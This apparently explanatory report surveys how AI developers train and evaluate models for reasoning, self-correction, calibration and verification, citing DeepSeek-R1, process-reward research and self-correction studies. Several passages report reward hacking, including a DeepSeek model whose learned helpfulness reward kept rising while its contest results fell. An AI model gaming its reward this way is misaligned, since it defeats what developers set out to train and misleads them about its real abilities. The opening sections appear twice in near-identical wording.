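# How Major AI Developers Work on Reasoning, Self-Checking, Uncertainty and Verification

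## What do AI developers mean by reliable reasoning, calibration and verification?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and DeepSeek build such models, and people use them for mathematics, programming, research and everyday questions of fact. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. A good deal of the companies' research therefore concerns reliability in a fairly narrow sense: whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound, whether the model catches its own mistakes, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether someone else can check the result.

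### How a language model comes to reason

Developers make a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (weights, or parameters) to improve its predictions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. The text isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses, so the model learns what people tend to write.

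Post-training then shapes the model for use. Developers train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may be based on human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often compute it by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores the individual steps. Both are vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

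A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because each new word depends on all the text so far, so the model can use a subtotal it has written in the next step. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Their model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school word problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

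The *International AI Safety Report* uses a riddle to compare a model that writes no chain of thought with a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long one before answering. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then fluently justifies that answer line by line. The reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before answering "coffee bean".

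All this takes extra computation while the model is answering, rather than during training. Developers call it test-time compute, and they can use it for one long chain of thought or for many separate attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its reasoning model o1, reports that o1 averaged 74% on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and generating 1,000 attempts and ranking them with a learned scoring model raised it to 93%. The last step took about 16 times as many attempts for a gain of ten points. More attempts don't always help. When Cobbe and colleagues had a scoring model pick from increasing numbers of candidates, results improved up to about 400 candidates and then got worse. They attribute the decline to wide searches eventually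 finding wrong solutions that the scoring model rates highly.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

A developer may want a model to reach right answers by sound steps, to find errors in its own work, to estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be right, or to produce work that other people can check. Progress on one of these goals is easy to mistake for progress on another. The o1 announcement, for instance, says the model learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, but the exam results it reports measure how often the final answer was right.

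Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, leaving 1/4. The answer is correct, so a marker who looks only at answers gives full marks. But the step is invalid, because the same cancellation turns 16/62 into 1/2, when the true value is about 0.26. If the model then reviews its work and reports no error, it has failed to find its own mistake. If it also says it is 95% sure, that confidence seems reasonable for this answer but will prove far too high after a few more fractions simplified the same way. The work does meet the remaining aim, which is to let others check the reasoning, because the model wrote out the cancellation. A teacher can spot the mistake there, but couldn't have if the model had written only "1/4".

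Cobbe and colleagues note that some of their model's solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning, and that their training procedure labelled those solutions as correct. Four years later, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) still found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for final answers often wrote invalid proofs. A model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to declare it correct even when a separate checking model easily found the flaws.

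### Calibration, with numbers

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, about 80 of which should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, so researchers collect many, sort them into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

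A model's confidence can come from its own text ("I am 80% sure") or from the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used these probabilities to test Anthropic's models and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models' calibration significantly worse. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of question and its format.

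For grading answers one at a time there is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take an answer given at 90%:

- if it is right, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01;
- if it is wrong, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

A model that always states 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which is the chance level on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states 90% on every answer, its average score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse than chance. If it states 60%, its average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the best it can get by stating the same number every time. Statisticians call a score that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one a proper scoring rule. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use the Brier score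 for this reason in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They subtract it from the usual reward for a correct answer, which on its own rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be nearly useless. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 obscure questions correctly and states 10% confidence every time. Its calibration error is zero, and its average Brier score is 0.09, the same as that of a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. But because its confidence never varies, the user can't use it to pick out the ten correct answers. Researchers measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from calibration.

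A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated, so developers have to show improvements in accuracy and calibration separately. Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer image classifier with a 5-layer design from 1998. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence matched its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

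### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. OpenAI gives the example of a widely used chatbot that, when researchers asked for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A developer or user can set a confidence target, so that the model answers only when its confidence is above that level. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model's answers are correct.

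Figures that OpenAI published for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show how much abstention affects results.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although o4-mini gave almost three times as many false answers. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered about 46% correctly and o4-mini 24%. That is a real improvement, but the newer model skipped about half the questions and still got more than half of the rest wrong.

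### Verifiers and the generation–verification gap

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer, a step or a proof is correct. Some verifiers are ordinary software, such as a set of tests for code or a small trusted program that checks every step of a formal proof, which is written in a language such as Lean. Others are language models, trained or simply asked to judge, and these make mistakes of their own.

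Verifiers are attractive because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The size of this difference is called the generation–verification gap. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. In the factual kind, a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" In the computational kind, a solution takes a long time to find but little time to check, as with a sudoku. In the aesthetic kind, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it.

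*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, made the idea measurable. A model writes many answers to a question, scores each one, and keeps only the ones it scores highly. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of all the answers and 70% of the kept ones are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. Dividing that by the 40 points of possible improvement gives a relative gap of 0.25, which allows a fairer comparison with a model that is already 99% accurate and can gain only one point.

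On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models, such as the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2, had a gap of zero or less under nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. With certain checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. So we can't assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Shao and colleagues state that, for written proofs, the gap was missing until they trained a model specifically to check.

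Even where there is a gap between recognising a correct answer and producing one, the checking can be poor. Davidson and colleagues trained eight openly available models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and the models generally learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained them further on a changed answer, the models gave the new answer, but when asked to check, they confirmed both the old and new answers as correct.

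### From trained verifiers to reasoning models

The line of work behind today's systems began in October 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school problems, labelled the solutions by their final answers, and trained a second model to predict the labels. Letting this verifier choose among 100 candidates helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Three months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google beat that system without extra training by putting eight worked examples into the prompt of a much larger model (*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). In July 2022 Anthropic published a study of models judging their own answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published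 a method of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek rewarded its experimental model only for correct final answers and for following a fixed format. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts that nobody had taught it. By July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI were solving five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

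### What kinds of evidence there are

A paper that describes its full method is the most useful kind of document for learning how a system works. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward formula, the training settings and the number of answers sampled per question, so other groups can try to repeat the work, but its test scores still come from the developer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows why this matters. DeepSeek used its own verifier to grade its model and those of OpenAI and Google on in-house problems, and a verifier from the same line had supplied the reward for training DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek's own experts graded the competition proofs. I think these results have some value, but outside graders would make them much stronger.

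## What do AI developers mean by reliable reasoning, calibration and verification?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and DeepSeek all build these models, which people use for mathematics, programming, research and everyday questions of fact. A model's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. The companies therefore do a good deal of research on reliability, which here means whether the reasoning behind an answer is sound, whether the model catches its own mistakes, whether its stated confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, and whether somebody else can check the result.

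### How a language model comes to reason

Developers make a model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers (its weights, or parameters) to improve its predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text isn't labelled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses, so the model learns what people tend to write.

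Developers then use post-training to shape the model for use. They show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward may follow human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a simple program can often compute it by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward scores the individual steps. Both are open to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

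A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because each new word depends on all the text so far, so the model can use a subtotal it has already written in the next step. At OpenAI, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that their model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school word problems when it wrote out its working, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

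The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then fluently justifies that answer line by line. A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues, and chooses the coffee bean.

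All this takes extra computation while the model is answering, rather than during training. Developers call this test-time compute, and they can use it for one long chain of thought or for many separate attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its reasoning model o1, gives results for the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and generating 1,000 attempts and ranking them with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The last ten points therefore took about 16 times as many attempts. Generating more attempts can also make results worse. When Cobbe and colleagues used a scoring model to choose among candidate solutions, results improved up to about 400 candidates and then declined. They attribute the decline to wrong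 solutions that the scoring model mistakenly rates highly, which a wide enough search eventually finds.

### Four aims that are easy to confuse

A developer may want a model to reach right answers by sound steps, to find errors in its own work, to accurately estimate how likely its answers are to be right, or to produce work that other people can check. Progress on one of these goals is easy to mistake for progress on another. The o1 announcement, for instance, says the model learned to recognise and correct its mistakes, but the exam results it reports measure how often the final answer was right.

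Suppose a model has to simplify the fraction 16/64. It strikes out the 6 on top and the 6 below and writes 1/4. The answer is correct, so a marker who looks only at answers gives full marks. But the method is invalid, because the same cancellation turns 16/62 into 1/2, when the true value is about 0.26. If the model then reviews its work and reports no error, it has failed to find its own mistake. If it adds that it is 95% sure, the correct answer makes that confidence look justified, but a few more fractions will show that it is far too high. The work is still easy for others to check, because any teacher can see the faulty cancellation, which would have been hidden if the model had written only "1/4".

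Cobbe and colleagues found that some of their model's solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning, and their training procedure labelled those solutions as correct. Four years later, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, still found that models rewarded for final answers often wrote invalid proofs. When they asked a model to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when a separate checking model easily found the flaws.

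### Calibration, with numbers

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual example of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, of which about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated, so researchers group many answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. It is zero when they match in every bin.

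A model's confidence can come from its own text ("I am 80% sure") or from the probabilities it computes internally for each possible next word. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) used the internal probabilities of Anthropic's models and found that the largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration significantly worse. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of question and its format.

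For grading answers one at a time there is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Take an answer given at 90%:

- if it is right, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01;
- if it is wrong, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

A model that always states 50% on yes-or-no questions gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the answers are, so 0.25 is the chance level. Overconfidence can lead to a worse, higher score. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it states 90% on every answer, its average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states 60%, its average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, the best it can get by stating the same number every time. Statisticians call a score a proper scoring rule if stating the true probability gives the best expected result. For this reason,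 *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward for a correct answer, which on its own is the same for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be nearly useless. For example, a model that gets 10 of 100 obscure questions right and states 10% confidence every time has a calibration error of zero. Its average Brier score is 0.09, the same as that of a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence. Because the first model's stated confidence never varies, users can't use it to identify the ten correct answers. Researchers separately measure a model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

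A more accurate model can also be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer image classifier with a 5-layer design from 1998. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, so a developer who has shown that a model is more accurate still has to show that it is better calibrated.

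### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. In an example from OpenAI, researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation, and it confidently gave three different titles, all of them wrong. A model can instead abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". A developer or user can set a confidence target, a level above which the model should answer and below which it should abstain. The target is useful only if the model's confidence is well calibrated.

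Taking abstentions into account considerably changes how to interpret the results OpenAI published for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini did clearly better on the questions it attempted, getting about 46% right against 24% for o4-mini. But the newer model declined more than half the questions and still got most of the rest wrong.

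### Verifiers and the generation–verification gap

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer, a step or a proof is correct. Some verifiers are ordinary software, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. Software can also check formal proofs, which are written in languages such as Lean that let a small trusted program check every step. Other verifiers are language models, which make mistakes of their own.

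Verifiers are attractive because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The generation–verification gap is the size of this difference in difficulty. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap. The first is factual, as when a model does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?", which may happen. The second is computational and arises when a solution takes a long time to find but little time to check, as with a sudoku. The third is aesthetic, as when a reader recognises great prose but can't write it.

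*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Amazon, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard, measures how much accuracy improves when a model filters its own answers. The model writes many answers to a question, scores each one, and keeps only those it scores well. The gap is the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of all the answers are right and 70% of the kept ones are, the gap is 10 percentage points. Dividing that by the 40 points of possible improvement gives a relative gap of 0.25, which allows a fairer comparison with a model that is already 99% accurate and can gain only one point.

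On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models, such as the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2, had a gap between checking and writing of zero or less under nearly every checking method, even though they solved some of the problems. With certain checking methods, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in pretraining. A given model therefore may not check answers better than it writes them. For proofs in ordinary language, Shao and colleagues describe the gap as missing, so they trained a model specifically to check them.

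Even where there is a gap between checking and producing answers, the checking can be poor. Davidson and colleagues trained eight openly available models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. The researchers then continued training with a changed answer. The models began producing the new answer, but when asked to check the old and new answers, they confirmed both as correct.

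### From trained verifiers to reasoning models

In October 2021, Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each of several thousand school problems, labelled the solutions by their final answers, and trained a second model to predict the labels. Letting this verifier choose among 100 candidates helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Three months later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from Google, beat that result without extra training by putting eight worked examples into the prompt of a model about three times as large. Anthropic's study of models judging their own answers followed in July 2022. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, trained by reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought, and in January 2025 DeepSeek published a method of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1*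 (2025). With rewards only for correct final answers and a fixed format, the accuracy of DeepSeek's experimental model on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its chains of thought grew longer and began to include checks and second attempts that it had not been taught. In July 2025 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

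### What kinds of evidence there are

A paper that describes its full method is the most useful kind of document for learning how a system works. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward formula, the training settings and the number of answers sampled per question, so other groups can try to reproduce the work. The test scores in such a paper still come from the developer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a DeepSeek verifier graded DeepSeek's model against models from OpenAI and Google on in-house problems, and DeepSeek's model had been trained on rewards from a DeepSeek verifier. DeepSeek's own experts graded the competition proofs. Grading by outside experts would make the results much stronger.

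A system card reports tests of a model that a developer releases. Its figures are for a named product (the SimpleQA figures above come from GPT-5's system card), but the developer chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Announcements usually contain less information. OpenAI published o1's scores without the training recipe and hid the raw chains of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason, so readers learned very little about how to build such a model. Press reports are often the only source on staffing, internal projects and plans. They can establish that someone made a claim about a method, but not that the method works.

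Outsiders who run a released model themselves provide the best evidence about its behaviour, since they usually gain nothing from a high score, but they tend to see only its answers. When Davidson and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models, they could not know which facts the training text contained, so they used stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers as stand-ins for topics with heavy, middling and thin coverage. The results matched the pattern in their controlled experiments, but the cause remains an inference. In outside tests, as in developers' own, the questions may have appeared in the model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as one reason for what it calls an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do better in tests than in real use.

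## How are models trained to reason, and can they correct their own mistakes?

*DeepSeek-R1* describes the best-documented case of a model learning to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first created an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then had people and another model rewrite some of R1-Zero's output to be more readable, and used the result as the starting point for R1, the version intended for users.

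### Learning from right and wrong answers

Each training step of R1-Zero went like this:

1. The model received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, all with answers that a program could check.
2. It wrote 16 answers to each question. Its choice of words was partly random, so the answers differed.
3. A program marked the answers. In mathematics, for example, a correct result earned 1 and any other result 0. The program added a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
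4. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same question. It then changed the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this cycle 10,400 times. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

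The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group of answers to the same question. Suppose the group has eight answers, two of them right, and ignore the format reward. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, so:

- each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73;
- each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65, and each wrong answer would get −0.38. If six were right, each right answer would get +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare results, such as a success on a hard question or a mistake on an easy one. If all eight answers are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The training questions therefore have to be ones the model gets right only some of the time.

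Two safeguards keep a single batch of answers from changing the model too much. The algorithm tracks how much more or less likely each answer has become since the model wrote it, and limits how much a large change can raise the score that training tries to maximize. It also applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

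An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually needs a second network, similar in size to the model being trained, to predict the reward a partly written answer will earn. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO once the researchers had tuned it carefully. GRPO's main benefit therefore seems to be saving computation and tuning.

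R1-Zero improved most on the hardest problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, its level 5 accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training. The run used 512 chips for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek estimates would cost $202,000 to rent, not counting the pretraining of the base model.

The model could have already picked up this style of reasoning from the web, since DeepSeek acknowledges that some pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test this, DeepSeek applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba that came out before o1. The trained model averaged 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-following version. So the training does teach something by itself, though from a much lower base. The starting model also matters a good deal. In DeepSeek's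 early trials, general models with 7 and 16 billion parameters didn't improve on the AIME at all, and they became repetitive as their answers grew longer.

For smaller models, imitation worked better than trial and error. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its larger models, and the Qwen model scored 72.6% on the AIME. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps scored 47.0%.

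DeepSeek's most quoted observation is that words associated with self-checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent in R1-Zero's chains of thought during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on and became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, so some of the later rise may reflect the higher limit. More importantly, a model can write "wait" without correcting anything. The conversational style of R1, the version for users, comes partly from DeepSeek, which selected and rewrote examples in the first person because users found them more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

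### Rewarding the answer or the steps

GRPO gives a whole answer a single advantage, so if a model strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and writes 1/4, training reinforces the faulty cancellation along with the correct result. *ProcessBench* (2024), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a collection of 3,400 step-by-step solutions in which people marked the earliest mistake. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those for school word problems and 18.8% of those for MATH contained a wrong step. The share was 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, two harder sets. The team sees correct answers reached through wrong steps as an underlying limitation of rewarding only final answers.

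A process reward is meant to fix this by scoring each step. The main experiment is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which trained two kinds of scoring model on solutions to MATH problems. The outcome scorer learned to predict whether a solution's final answer was right. The process scorer learned from people's labels, which marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The published dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

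The labellers stopped at the first wrong step, which kept the comparison between the two scorers fairly simple. For a correct solution, both scorers receive the same information: every step is fine. For a wrong one, the labels show both scorers that there is a mistake, but show only the process scorer where it is.

OpenAI mostly showed the labellers solutions that the current process scorer had rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The scorer must have rated at least one step incorrectly in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it. In a smaller simulation, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

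To score a whole solution, the process scorer estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give about 82%. If one of the ten drops to 30%, the total falls to 25%, so a single doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. Lightman and colleagues then used a fixed model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, to write many solutions to each test problem, and used the scorer to choose one. The solutions chosen with the process scorer had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems that the researchers had held back for testing. The outcome scorer did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process scorer's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased.

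MATH problems circulate online, so the team also used recent exams that the model could not have seen in pretraining, with 100 solutions per exam question.

| Exam | Questions | Process scorer | Outcome scorer | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
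| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process scorer did best on every exam, although some of the margins were small. In calculus, it answered three more questions correctly than majority voting, which picks the most common answer without using a learned scorer. The outcome scorer did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams.

The two scorers had learned from different solutions, which complicates the comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process scorer in place of human labellers, and step-by-step feedback again produced the better scorer. Uesato and colleagues had found in 2022 that both kinds of feedback led to similar accuracy on school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think the two studies' results differ because of the number of labels, since in their own data a small amount of step-by-step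 feedback did about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback.

Despite these results, DeepSeek left process rewards out of R1, and its paper lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is correct, since automatic labels may be unreliable and human ones don't scale. DeepSeek also writes that using a learned step scorer during training "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the scorer to keep up takes more computation.

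The two companies' findings can be reconciled because they concern different uses of a scorer. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among finished solutions, never to train the model that wrote them, and DeepSeek agrees that process scorers are good at choosing. A scorer's errors matter much more in reinforcement learning, because training keeps changing the model's weights to raise the score, even where the scorer is wrong. DeepSeek saw this happen with a different learned scorer, which rated how helpful R1's answers were. The reward kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly warns that models trained directly on step scorers can exploit quirks of the scorer without reasoning any better.

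Step scorers were also less dependable on unfamiliar problems. In *ProcessBench*, a judge must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, so a judge that approves everything gets 100% on the sound solutions, 0% on the flawed ones, and 0 overall. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of such tests, most existing step scorers coped poorly with problems harder than school mathematics and MATH. They often did worse than general language models that researchers had simply asked to criticise each step, and worse than a scorer the team had trained on PRM800K. The openly available QwQ-32B-Preview found errors about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o but less well than o1-mini, a small reasoning model.

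Detailed labels still seem to matter. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared scorers on *ProcessBench*, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had extra large-scale step-by-step feedback, did best overall. A scorer trained on automatically guessed step labels did very badly.

R1's training also left out mathematical proofs because DeepSeek found it hard to tell whether they were correct. DeepSeek later trained a proof-checking model for *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

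### Asking a model to look again

A simpler method is to ask the model to review its answer and try again. Several papers in 2023 reported large gains from this. Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the gains depended on help a model wouldn't normally have.

In the earlier experiments, the researchers checked the model's answer against the correct one and asked the model to try again only if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure and then took the answer key away, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, the school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

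| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When an answer key determines which answers a model revises, its accuracy can't fall, because its correct answers are left alone. GPT-3.5 improved from 75.8% to 89.7% this way on CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options. A model that started at 75.8% and picked an untried option at random each time the key rejected its answer would reach about 88% after two rounds. Guessing could therefore account for most of GPT-3.5's improvement, without the model finding any mistakes itself.

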